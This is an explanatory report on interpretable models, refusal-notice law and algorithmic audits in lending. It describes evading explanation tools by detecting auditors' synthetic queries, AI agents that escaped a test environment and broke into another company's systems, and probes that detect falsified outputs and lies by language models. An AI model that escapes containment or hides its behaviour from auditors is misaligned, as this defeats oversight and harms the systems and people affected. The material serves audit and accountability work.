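Different models often reach nearly the same accuracy on the same task. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set consists of all models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses the Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one, to show when an accurate simple model must exist. It treats each model as a point, with models that make similar predictions close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ. If the Rashomon set is big enough to contain a ball of radius δ, there is a simple model within δ of the ball's centre, and therefore in the set. If the set has room for several separate balls, it contains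 several simple models.

Noise in the data enlarges the set of models that predict about equally well, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). Whether a borrower repays depends partly on illness, divorce and redundancy, which are not on the application form. No model can predict these, and many models therefore stop improving at about the same accuracy. The sound a wing section makes depends on physical quantities that engineers have measured, so a flexible model can keep improving. Decisions about people's futures are usually closer to the loan example.

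*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that if several different algorithms do about equally well, the set of good models is probably large. On GiveMeSomeCredit, the EBM, the boosted trees and most of the neural networks score between 0.865 and 0.867. On the wing data, the errors range from 1.1 to 5.3. The proof does not show how to find the simple model, and the search can be slow. The proof also assumes that a simple model is always nearby, which may be false.

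When several models are equally accurate, a situation called multiplicity, they can still disagree about individual applicants. Two models that are each wrong about 10 applicants in 100 may be wrong about different people, so switching models could change the answer for up to 20 in 100. An applicant can fairly ask why her loan depended on the lender's choice of model. The lender can also look among these models for one that treats groups more equally, and it can hardly claim that it needed an unreadable model for accuracy.

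### What one point of accuracy costs a lender

Suppose a lender receives 20,000 applications a year for loans of €10,000. It loses €5,000 on average when a borrower defaults and earns €900 when a borrower repays. A model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 200 more wrong decisions a year. The cost depends on which kind of mistake they are:

| The 200 extra mistakes | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
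| All are good borrowers refused | €180,000 |
| Half of each kind | €590,000 |
| All are defaulters approved | €1,000,000 |

With an even split, the cost is about €30 per application. That could pay for several analysts, so a lender that would actually lose a point of accuracy has a reason to prefer the black box. The loss is probably much smaller for the credit datasets above, though AUC does not convert directly into accuracy at a particular cut-off. The calculation also leaves out the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant, and what the lender saves because a readable model is easier to explain and check.

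### When a regulator should allow the black box

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, argue that a regulator should often let firms keep complex models and should audit those models with a tool designed for the harm it wants to prevent. In their argument, a lender wants the most accurate score, while the regulator also wants, for example, a smaller gap between ethnic groups. The lender's model is too complex for the regulator to examine in full.

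The regulator has two options. It can require a simple model with a few variables, which it can read and control completely. Or it can allow any model and require a summary of how strongly the scores rise or fall with a few chosen variables. It then sets limits on the summary, and the lender decides everything else.

The formal result rests on several assumptions. The lender minimises its average squared prediction error. The summary is a linear regression of the scores on the chosen variables. The regulator also judges a model by squared distance, but from its own ideal score, and it knows how the data are distributed. Call the lender's ideal score *f*, the regulator's ideal *r*, the chosen variables *x* and their weights *b*. The regulator should then allow the black box if

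smallest average of (*f* − *r* − *b*·*x*)² < smallest average of (*r* − *b*·*x*)²

The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses. The right side is the accuracy the regulator gives up, by its own standard, if it insists on a simple model. A simplicity rule is therefore better when the ideal model is nearly simple, or when the disagreement is large and spread across too many variables for a short summary to capture.

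The choice of variables for the summary is crucial. Suppose a hiring manager's model uses college degrees and résumé gaps, and women have more gaps. A summary of how the model treats degrees may describe most of its behaviour and still miss the harm to women. Blattner and colleagues call this an agnostic audit, whereas a targeted audit would examine the gaps. They prove that the best variables for auditing differences between groups are those that predict group membership, even if other variables predict loan default better.

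They tested this on about 300,000 US credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The files contained 518 variables. The researchers inferred ethnicity from names and addresses. The black box was a set of boosted trees, and the simple models and the audits used five variables each. Giving everyone the same score would have produced an error of about 0.130.

| Rule | Approval gap, majority over minority (percentage points) | Squared error |
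|---|---|---|
| Black box, no audit | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Simple model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Simple model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.114 |
| Black box, agnostic audit | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Black box, targeted audit | 0.0 | 0.103 |

The black box with a targeted audit was more accurate and more equal than either simple model. In a second test, where the regulator worried about a recession instead, the audited black boxes again did better, though targeting the audit made less difference.

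The second test also shows that using a crude model can reduce accuracy and lose money. In a good economy, the lender's black box approved 53.4% of eventual defaulters and 89.7% of those who repaid, while the five-variable model approved 63.2% and 88.2%. If 3,000 of the 20,000 applicants in the earlier example would default, the five-variable model would approve 294 more of them and refuse 246 more good borrowers. This would lower accuracy by 2.7 points and cost about €1.7 million a year.

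These results are strong evidence against a rule that limits lenders to five variables and fixed weights, but few supporters of interpretable models want such a rule. In Blattner and colleagues' data, a logistic model with all 518 variables reached an AUC of 0.863, against 0.867 for boosted trees, so much of the simple model's loss of accuracy came from discarding variables. A model with 518 weights is also too large for anyone to read, but a GAM with 20 or 30 well-chosen features, which they did not test, might have come close to the same AUC.

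The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the data and its own ideal score well enough to set the limits, and that the lender obeys them exactly. An agency with few staff might enforce a simplicity rule more reliably. The audit also addresses only the harm the regulator has thought of. It can remove a gap in approvals without giving any rejected applicant a reason for her refusal.

Rudin's stricter proposal would ban a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists, which would lead to disputes over whether scores as close as 0.865 and 0.867 count as equal. Rudin also proposes a milder rule, which would make an organisation that introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This fits well with Blattner and colleagues' approach, because it would show a regulator how much accuracy a simplicity rule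 would sacrifice before it chose between that rule and an audit. The organisation would need to make a serious attempt to build interpretable models with modern methods, since it could otherwise easily justify its black box by comparing it with a poor scorecard.

### Decisions that use a large language model

A welfare office might use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to read a claimant's file and recommend a decision or draft the letter. A points card cannot do this, because the file contains free text, such as letters and case notes, rather than a fixed list of facts. The draft will probably give reasons, but the model generates those too, and they may not match what produced the recommendation.

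The office should first check whether it needs the model for the whole decision. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that neural networks generally do best where data are plentiful, but that boosted trees generally beat them on tabular data. If the relevant facts are already in a table, a readable model is a serious alternative. If they are in letters, the language model could extract facts such as the claimant's rent and the date she lost her job, and a points card could use them to make the recommendation. The black box would then only extract facts, which a caseworker can check against the letter, although the caseworker must also look for facts it left out.

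Some judgements, such as whether a personal statement shows exceptional hardship, cannot be reduced to a list of facts. For these, the office must choose between a language model whose workings nobody can read and a human decision. If it uses the model, it has to rely on evidence about results. A targeted audit is still possible in principle, because it needs only the model's scores and a few facts about each claimant. It becomes much harder if the model produces prose without a score, if the same file gets a different recommendation the next day, or if the provider updates the model after the audit. The office would need to keep using the same version, save every input and output, and run the same files repeatedly to see how often the answer changes.

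## Explaining a refusal to the person refused

A lender that uses an opaque model must still give reasons when it refuses someone. For the woman who applied for €10,000, whose 9% risk was just above the 8% cut-off, the lender needs software to estimate which facts about her mattered most. The result depends on choices that the law largely leaves to the lender, and she could receive different reasons depending on which of two defensible choices it makes.

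### Notices from American lenders

Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a US lender that refuses credit to send the applicant an adverse action notice. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the lender's reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and the principal ones, so citing "internal standards" or a failed credit score is not enough.

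The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons for refusal to accurately describe factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the notice must list "age of automobile", even if she cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. A lender that refuses someone on the score alone cannot give reasons that a loan officer thought of later. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

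But the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against her. Under the commentary, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lawful notice can therefore leave the applicant guessing what was wrong.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the view that lenders could not use an algorithm so complex that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. The CFPB (2023) added that a lender using AI could not pick reasons from the checklist on the agency's sample form when none of them was accurate. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

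The duty to explain a refusal survives the withdrawal of the circulars because it comes from the regulation. Regulation B contains no exception for complicated models. The CFPB amended it in July 2026, but the three major changes listed in Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* concern discrimination, discouraging applicants and special lending programmes, not notices. A lender that cannot identify the reasons for its model's decisions is therefore still breaking the rule, though lenders and applicants no longer have a regulator publicly committed to that reading. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on using the withdrawn documents in court.

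Supervision may be weaker too. The campaign group Better Markets says AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

### The European court rulings

In the EU, the right to an explanation comes mainly from Article 15 of the GDPR. For years, a lender and a credit bureau could each refer the applicant to the other, because the bureau said it made no decision and the lender did not know how the bureau had calculated the score. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that a bureau's score can itself count as a decision, in which case the bureau must explain the logic behind it to the applicant.

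On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what a company must explain about an automated decision (C-203/22). SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached the assessment. The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It need not hand over the algorithm, and doing so would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

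Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that this did not justify an outright refusal, and it ruled out national laws that always put trade secrets ahead of the right of access. A company that believes an answer would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests and decides how much the applicant may see. In the loan example, a judge might let the woman learn that her debt counted most and how much lower it needed to be, while keeping the trees confidential. That would probably satisfy both sides, since she does not need the trees. But CK's dispute went on for years, and someone who needs a loan this month cannot wait for a court to inspect the model.

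Borrowers have had another way to challenge a refusal since 20 November 2026, when the revised Consumer Credit Directive began to apply. Under Article 18(8), as SmarterArticles describes it, an applicant can ask for a clear explanation of her creditworthiness assessment, have a person step in, give her own view and request a review of the decision. The article applies if the assessment involves automated processing, while the GDPR right requires the decision to be "solely" automated. A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty by having a loan officer sign off each refusal. The details depend on the country, because a directive takes effect through national law. The AI Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, probably does not help the applicant yet.

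Article 22 of the GDPR currently lets a firm make a solely automated decision about a contract only if this is "necessary", and a critic can argue that automation is never necessary when a person could decide instead. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, still under negotiation in August 2026, would rule out that argument by allowing such decisions even when a person could have made them. This would make automated refusals easier to justify, but it would not remove the right to information in Article 15.

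### Colorado's plain-language explanation

Colorado's statute requires a plain description to be sent after a refusal, but leaves it to the attorney general's rules to set how specific that description must be. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026, a month before the duties start, that the state's Department of Law had adopted those rules.

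The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), asked for much more than the statute does. The department revised it in October and again before adopting it, so firms need to check each of these points against the final text. Under the draft, a notice had to contain:

- the decision, and what the software and any human reviewers contributed to it, for example that an automated score counted as much as the interviewers' scores
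- the principal reasons, in specific terms
- any inference behind those reasons and the data it came from, such as a guess about an applicant's social status from her address and past jobs
- any score behind them, such as a tenant's 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage, and the data used to calculate it.

The last two items go further than Regulation B, which lets a lender list "length of employment" without revealing that it used this to guess something else. The draft was more lenient elsewhere, accepting "credit score and length of employment" as specific even though an applicant cannot tell from "credit score" which of her debts or payments caused the problem.

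These requirements would affect which products firms can buy. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips concluded in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that employers could not use a tool for decisions in Colorado if its vendor could not supply the principal reasons for an individual result. The retail chain in the earlier example would need to ask the German company for those reasons before January, because a score from 0 to 100 does not include them.

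The US Chamber of Commerce objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the October version still went beyond the statute and that firms needed at least twelve months after the final text. The department offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber has a point about timing, because a firm cannot add explanations of refusals to a vendor's product in a few weeks.

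Colorado gives firms more freedom than the EU does to withhold trade secrets. According to IRMI's *Colorado Automated Decision Making Law Deployer Obligations*, a firm may withhold them if it tells the consumer it has done so, and it does not have to show them to a judge or regulator first.

### How software picks the reasons

A lender that uses a points card finds the main reason for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with a group's average. The CFPB's commentary lets the lender use either applicants who only just passed or all applicants as the group. Suppose a refused applicant got 20 points for debt and 15 for time in his job. Applicants who only just passed averaged 30 and 32, so he fell 10 points short on debt and 17 on time in his job, and time in his job is the main reason. All applicants averaged 38 and 30. Compared with them, he fell 18 points short on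 debt and 15 on time in his job, and debt is the main reason.

A black box has no points to compare, because the effect of one fact depends on the others. The usual solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a group of players fairly. Here the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and that of a chosen reference person. Feature *i* gets

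φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *n* is the number of features and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The term v(S) is the model's score for an invented person who has the applicant's values for the features in *S* and the reference person's values for all the others. The difference in the second bracket is therefore what happens to the score when feature *i* switches to the applicant's value. The first bracket is a weight. It makes the result equal to the average effect of that switch over every order in which the features could switch.

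Two features can be added in only two orders. Suppose the model gives a default risk of 0.34 for an applicant with late payments and high card use, and 0.10 for the typical applicant used as the reference. It gives 0.22 with his late payments alone and 0.16 with his high card use alone.

- If late payments switch first, they add 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12. If they switch second, they add 0.34 − 0.16 = 0.18. The average is 0.15.
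- If card use switches first, it adds 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06. If it switches second, it adds 0.34 − 0.22 = 0.12. The average is 0.09.

The contributions add up to 0.24, exactly the gap between 0.34 and 0.10, and "late payments" heads the notice. Now let the lender compare the same applicant with someone who uses credit cards very little and has a risk of 0.05:

| | Typical applicant as reference | Light card user as reference |
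|---|---|---|
| Risk of the reference person | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| With his late payments alone | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| With his high card use alone | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| With both | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Contribution of late payments | 0.15 | 0.115 |
| Contribution of card use | 0.09 | 0.175 |

The main reason is now card use, although the model, the applicant and his score are the same and the arithmetic is correct both times. The reason differs because the first calculation compares his risk with that of a typical applicant, and the second with that of a light card user.

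Comparing this man with approved borrowers explains his refusal better than comparing him with the typical applicant. If the cut-off is 8%, the lender would refuse the typical applicant too, so that comparison cannot show why it refused him and approved others. This is an argument for using the commentary's first comparison group, people who just passed, even though the rule permits both groups.

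A notice with four reasons would list both factors in this example, so the change would affect only their order. With 20 or 30 features, a different reference can remove a reason from the list. The way the data are organised can also do this. Suppose debt contributes 0.08 to a score and five other factors contribute 0.05 each. If the model receives debt as two nearly identical features, such as total debt and monthly repayments, each may get 0.04. Although debt is the most important factor, it then drops out of the top four.

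The calculation also gets large, because twenty features have more than a million possible sets. General-purpose software therefore works from a sample, and the order of the smaller contributions can change from one run to the next. Faster exact methods exist for tree-based models. Many of the invented people also could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The model had no such people in its training data, so its scores for them may be almost arbitrary, but those scores still affect the reasons a real applicant receives.

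Readable models avoid some of this. In an additive model without charts for pairs of features, debt adds the same amount regardless of the order in which features are switched, so the lender can read its contribution directly from the curve. The lender still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, as in the points card example.

### "You would have been approved if"

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. For the woman with the €10,000 application, it might be that the lender would have approved the loan if her debts had been 39% of her income instead of 42%. SmarterArticles trace the idea's popularity to a 2018 paper by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, and it closely resembles the Court of Justice's suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The software looks for the smallest change to her data that brings the score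 below the cut-off:

minimise distance(*x*, *x′*) subject to score(*x′*) < 0.08

Here *x* is her application and *x′* is the altered one. The lender only has to be able to run the model many times, not see inside it. It also has to define distance, which means deciding whether paying off €1,500 is a bigger change than staying in a job for another year.

A counterfactual can show a refused applicant that he needs more than one change, which a ranked list of contributions does not. The man with a risk of 0.34 might read in such a list that late payments were his main problem. If his payment record had matched the light card user's, his risk would still have been 0.17, more than twice the cut-off. With the light card user's habits and his own late payments, it would have been 0.11, also above the cut-off, so he needs both changes.

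Advice on how to reverse a refusal is useless if the applicant cannot follow it. She cannot change her age or the fact that she missed a payment last year. A sensible program treats such features as fixed, but it may then find no change that would get her approved. In that case, the honest explanation is that she has to wait until the missed payment no longer counts.

Advice can also fail when she does follow it. Suppose the notice tells her that €300 more a month would have been enough. She finds a better-paid job, but her time in the current job drops to zero, which raises her score again. The program had changed only her income and held everything else fixed. Or suppose she spends eight months paying off debt, and in that time the lender retrains the model or lowers the cut-off to 7%. A lender that wants people to rely on its advice could promise to honour it for a fixed period, at the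 risk of making some loans that its newer model would refuse.

A refusal usually has many possible counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which to send. For example, it may suit the lender to suggest borrowing less, while adding a second earner to the application would suit the applicant better. Two or three alternatives would be more useful to her than one.

### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools, and 21 of them had run into conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers then applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets, including German credit records and the COMPAS data. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, in what order, and even whether a feature raised or lowered the score.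 Data scientists tended to settle such conflicts by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

When explanation methods disagree about why an applicant was refused, the lender can choose which explanation to give her. If one method lists her postcode and another lists her income, the lender has an obvious reason to prefer the second, and she will never see the first. The disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong, since they may measure different things.

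A dishonest lender could go further and build a model that discriminates on real applications but looks harmless to explanation software. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, which is named after two popular explanation tools. Both tools test a model on invented applicants, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise these and switched to an innocuous model whenever it found one. On the German credit data, they could hide a model that decided by sex. The method requires deliberate fraud, so the result is little evidence about ordinary lenders, but an inspector cannot treat a harmless explanation as proof that a model does not discriminate.

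Tests on realistic lending models are more encouraging. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by the American research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, compared commercial and open-source tools on credit models. Some tools reliably identified features that drove the models' decisions, even in complex models. No tool was best at every task, and the results depended on how carefully people used it. To meet its duty, a lender therefore has to test the tool on its own model, even if the software is well known.

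The test is simple. The lender takes 1,000 refused applications, replaces the four factors named in each notice with an approved borrower's values, and scores the applications again. It then repeats this with four factors chosen at random. If replacing the named factors lowers the predicted risk by 6 points on average and replacing the random ones lowers it by 5, the notices are hardly better than guesses. The test also catches a common shortcut, in which software matches each feature to the nearest phrase on a standard list even when the phrase does not quite fit.

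### Whether applicants can use the reasons

An accurate list of reasons may not reveal that the decision was wrong. SmarterArticles report that three researchers in Germany have shown that this is a mathematical limit of the most popular methods. The contributions always add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference, whether or not the score is right. In the worked case, if a credit bureau has put someone else's late payments on the man's file, the software will correctly report that late payments raised his score by 0.15.

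An applicant can spot a mistake in his file only if he sees the data as well as the reasons. "Late payments" may leave him puzzled or resigned, but "two late payments, in March and June 2026, on a card from Bank A" lets him answer that he has never had such a card. Regulation B does not require that detail. Colorado's right of correction comes closer to doing so. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, writes that banks will have to show customers the data that AI used to refuse them. For an applicant with an error in his file, this is probably more useful than a better ranking of reasons.

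Experiments also suggest that people can prefer one kind of explanation without learning more from it. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) asked 127 volunteers to predict a simple AI system's decisions in new cases after reading counterfactual explanations of its earlier decisions, ordinary causal explanations or no explanation. Those who read counterfactuals predicted better than those who read no explanation, but no better than those who read causal explanations. Yet they were more satisfied with their explanations, and trusted them more, than the causal group. Participants also understood yes-or-no facts more easily than quantities, which is awkward for lending, where debt, income and card use are all quantities.

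The volunteers were predicting a toy system's behaviour, and none had just been refused a loan. The experiment therefore supports the narrow conclusion that a lender should not judge its notices by asking customers whether they found them clear. The lender would learn more by counting how many recipients correct an error, change something and reapply, or get approved the next time.

An explanation can help people who are refused a loan, although some legal scholars are more pessimistic. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 systematic review found that most research meant to connect explanation methods with the law fails to do so, and a Polish scholar calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". That goes too far for lending, because a notice with the true reason and the figure behind it lets some applicants find mistakes and lets others see that they have no realistic chance this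 year. The notice does much less for an applicant whose data are correct but for whom the model's prediction is wrong, because nothing in it can show her that error.

### A checklist for judging a notice

Suppose the woman receives this notice: "We refused your application mainly because your debts are 42% of your income. At 39% we would have approved it. We took your debt figures from Bureau B's report of 3 November, and you can dispute them here." An auditor or the lender can check four things about this notice.

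| Quality | How to check it | A notice that fails |
|---|---|---|
| True to the model | Change the named factors and score the application again. Her risk should fall clearly further than when random factors change, and at 39% it should be below the cut-off. | The software lists "insufficient income" because the standard form has no phrase for what the model used. |
| Specific | Ask whether the same words could go to most refused applicants. | "You did not meet our lending criteria." |
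| Stable | Run the explanation again, then with another reasonable reference and with her income €10 higher. The same reasons should stay on the list. | Debt is the main reason on Monday and is missing on Tuesday. |
| Usable | Check that she can compare the figure with her own records, dispute it, and tell what change would help and whether she can make it. | "Length of residence." |

The lender should choose the reference group and the method before it sends any notices, and record both with the version of the model. Otherwise nobody can repeat the calculation or tell whether the lender picked the explanation that suited it. If two reasonable reference groups give different main reasons, the simplest remedy is to list both reasons.

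## Getting the access and records an audit needs

A refusal notice covers only one applicant. To find out whether the lender in the earlier examples refuses women too often, an auditor needs records of thousands of applications and some access to the model. She depends on the lender for nearly all of this.

### What to ask for before testing

The auditor first needs a written question and a standard for answering it. For example, an auditor could test whether a lender's refusal rate in 2026 was more than five percentage points higher for women than for men. Two competent auditors should agree on the answer, but they might never agree on whether the lender's model is fair. Someone other than the lender should set the five-point threshold.

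The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) found that the accounting firm EY used the wording of the law as its criteria for auditing Facebook, and relied on Facebook's managers to define vague terms. For example, the law requires platforms to suspend people who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook had defined "frequently" as seven or more violations in a year, and EY did not discuss whether that threshold was too high. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, excluded legal interpretation.

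The auditor then needs five things from the lender:

- Decision logs record each application, score and outcome. The Dutch ministry lacked such records and could not reconstruct which families its model had selected.
- The model version matters because a lender that retrained its model in June used two models that year, and a test of one says little about the other.
- Training-data documentation shows where the old loan records came from and which borrowers they left out.
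- Demographic data let her sort the decisions by sex, age or ethnicity.
- Query access lets her send the model applications of her own, for example the same one twice with different postcodes.

The law requires some of the access and records an audit needs. Verma and colleagues list the articles of the EU AI Act that require records. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the postponement did not change the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. Colorado's law takes effect earlier, unless a court blocks it, but requires less.

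| What the auditor needs | EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Colorado SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision logs | Article 12 requires automatic logging, and deployers keep logs for at least six months | Compliance records for at least three years, which may not include every score |
| Model version | Articles 11 and 18, on technical documentation and keeping it | A refused applicant can ask for the version |
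| Training-data documentation | Articles 10 and 11 | Developers describe the categories of data to deployers |
| Demographic data | No general duty to collect it | No general duty to collect it |
| Query access | For supervisory authorities | No general right for outside auditors |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a yearly audit. An auditor who arrives in January to examine the previous year could find that the lender has lawfully deleted all its logs from before July. Whoever orders the audit should therefore tell the lender at the start of the year to keep them.

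Demographic data are harder to get. Lenders often don't know an applicant's ethnicity, and US law generally bars them from asking about it outside mortgage lending. The auditor can infer it from names and addresses, as Blattner and colleagues did with American credit files, but some of the inferences will be wrong. She can also ask applicants in a voluntary survey that the lender's loan staff never see, though those who answer may differ from those who don't.

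### Levels of access

Auditors and firms mostly argue about how far inside the model the auditor may look. For the credit model with 500 trees, the main levels are these:

| Access | What the auditor sees | What she can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | "Approve" or "refuse" for each application she sends | How refusal rates differ between groups, and whether changing one fact changes the decision |
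| Scores as well (grey-box) | The 9% risk behind a refusal | How close applicants were to the cut-off, and whether another cut-off would narrow the gap |
| Full internals (white-box) | All 500 trees | Whether the model uses a forbidden fact, including in rare cases her queries never reached |
| Internals and development records | Training data, code, earlier test results and interviews with staff | How a gap arose, and whether the lender knew about it |

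With white-box access, the auditor can also run the model on her own computer and check that it reproduces the scores in the logs. She can't read 500 trees as she would a points card, so most of her work is still testing. Even full access to the model doesn't show how staff use its results, so she also needs records of their work.

### Why firms resist, and the usual compromises

Firms have reasons to limit even black-box access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which people used ordinary queries to work out properties of a model, extract some of its training data or train a copy. A lender's training data contain borrowers' debts and missed payments, so a leak would harm them as well as the firm. Each copy of the model kept outside the lender's own servers also increases the risk of theft.

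To protect a firm's secrets, an auditor can work in a secure room on the firm's computers and take away only her results, or she can sign a confidentiality agreement. The DSA requires platforms to open their data and premises to auditors, who must keep what they learn confidential. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, points out that under the law this confidentiality must not impair the audit. Platforms can also remove sensitive passages from the public version of the audit report.

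Lawmakers can instead reserve the deepest access for a regulator. Article 74 of the AI Act gives supervisory authorities access to the documentation and data sets of high-risk systems. The authorities can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. This protects trade secrets well, but the access is of little use if the authority has nobody who can analyse what it receives.

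These compromises can severely limit an audit. In 2026 autonomous agents from the AI company OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. A firm might defend each of these limits separately, but together they gave OpenAI a say over the questions, the evidence and the published findings. Giving auditors access in a secure room is a reasonable compromise only if they decide what to examine there.

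### What deeper access adds

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from deeper access, compared with more queries or more computing power. They simulated the auditor by training a neural network, which they call a probe, to carry out an audit. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's output. At higher levels, it also received the raw score behind the output, and then the model's hidden layers, which hold the intermediate steps of its calculation. The researchers ran each combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times.

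The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups in a model's average prediction. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that give a yes-or-no answer. Each learned from 5,000 invented examples and used five facts about an invented person, including the person's group. Some were trained to widen the gap and others to narrow it, so that its true size varied. The probe learned from 1,155 of these classifiers, and its final test used 253 it had not seen. For each estimate, it received 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, with the classifier's responses. The researchers measured the true gap on a separate sample of 10,000.

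| What the researchers increased | Reduction in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Queries, from 4 to 100 (with probes of at least 10,000 parameters) | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Size of the probe, from 500 to 200,000 parameters | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Access, from outputs only to all hidden layers | 0.01 to 0.03 |

An error of 0.10 means the estimate is off by ten percentage points, so extra queries could turn a useless estimate into a usable one, but deeper access rarely could. With 100 queries and a large probe, outputs alone gave quite accurate estimates. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

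The second task, which used another 1,500 small classifiers, was to tell whether a firm had reported its model's genuine answer to a query. The researchers scored the probe by how often it rated a false answer as more suspicious than a genuine one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With outputs alone, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. That brings the average with full access to about 0.69, which is better than guessing but far too unreliable to accuse a firm of falsifying its answers.

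The third task was to detect lies by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With that layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. Layers further in added 0.01 or less on average. But even with full access and the most data, the probe averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in its training data. A welfare office that used such a detector on its own language model therefore could not assume that a high laboratory score would carry over to its case files.

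### How far the results reach

The small classifiers are very different from a real credit model. They used five inputs and invented data, and they were neural networks, whereas boosted trees have no hidden layers to inspect. The researchers trained the probe on more than a thousand models whose true gaps they knew, and a real auditor would have no such set. Goyal and colleagues warn that their curves do not represent all audit tasks. Some of their charts show the best of the 64 runs, so a typical result would be somewhat worse.

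The exact figures therefore should not guide an audit of a lender. The finding that queries matter more than access for measuring a gap probably does carry over, because a gap is a difference between two groups' rates, and estimating those rates takes many decisions. An auditor can check this without a probe by counting approvals. If about half of applicants are approved, comparing 50 men with 50 women gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, while comparing 5,000 of each gives about two points. Seeing the model's internals would not make up for the missing 9,900 applications, which a lender with 20,000 applicants a year can supply from its logs.

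Casper and colleagues titled their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. That claim is too broad if the auditor only wants to measure a gap, but much stronger if she wants to know why the gap exists or whether the model contains a rule that her queries missed. The second task of Goyal and colleagues also supports the claim, though less obviously. An auditor can measure a gap from outputs alone only if the outputs are genuine, and outputs alone could not show that they were. She must either look deeper into the model or get her evidence in a way the firm cannot influence.

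### Making sure the evidence is genuine

An audited firm can game a test if it knows what the auditor will examine.

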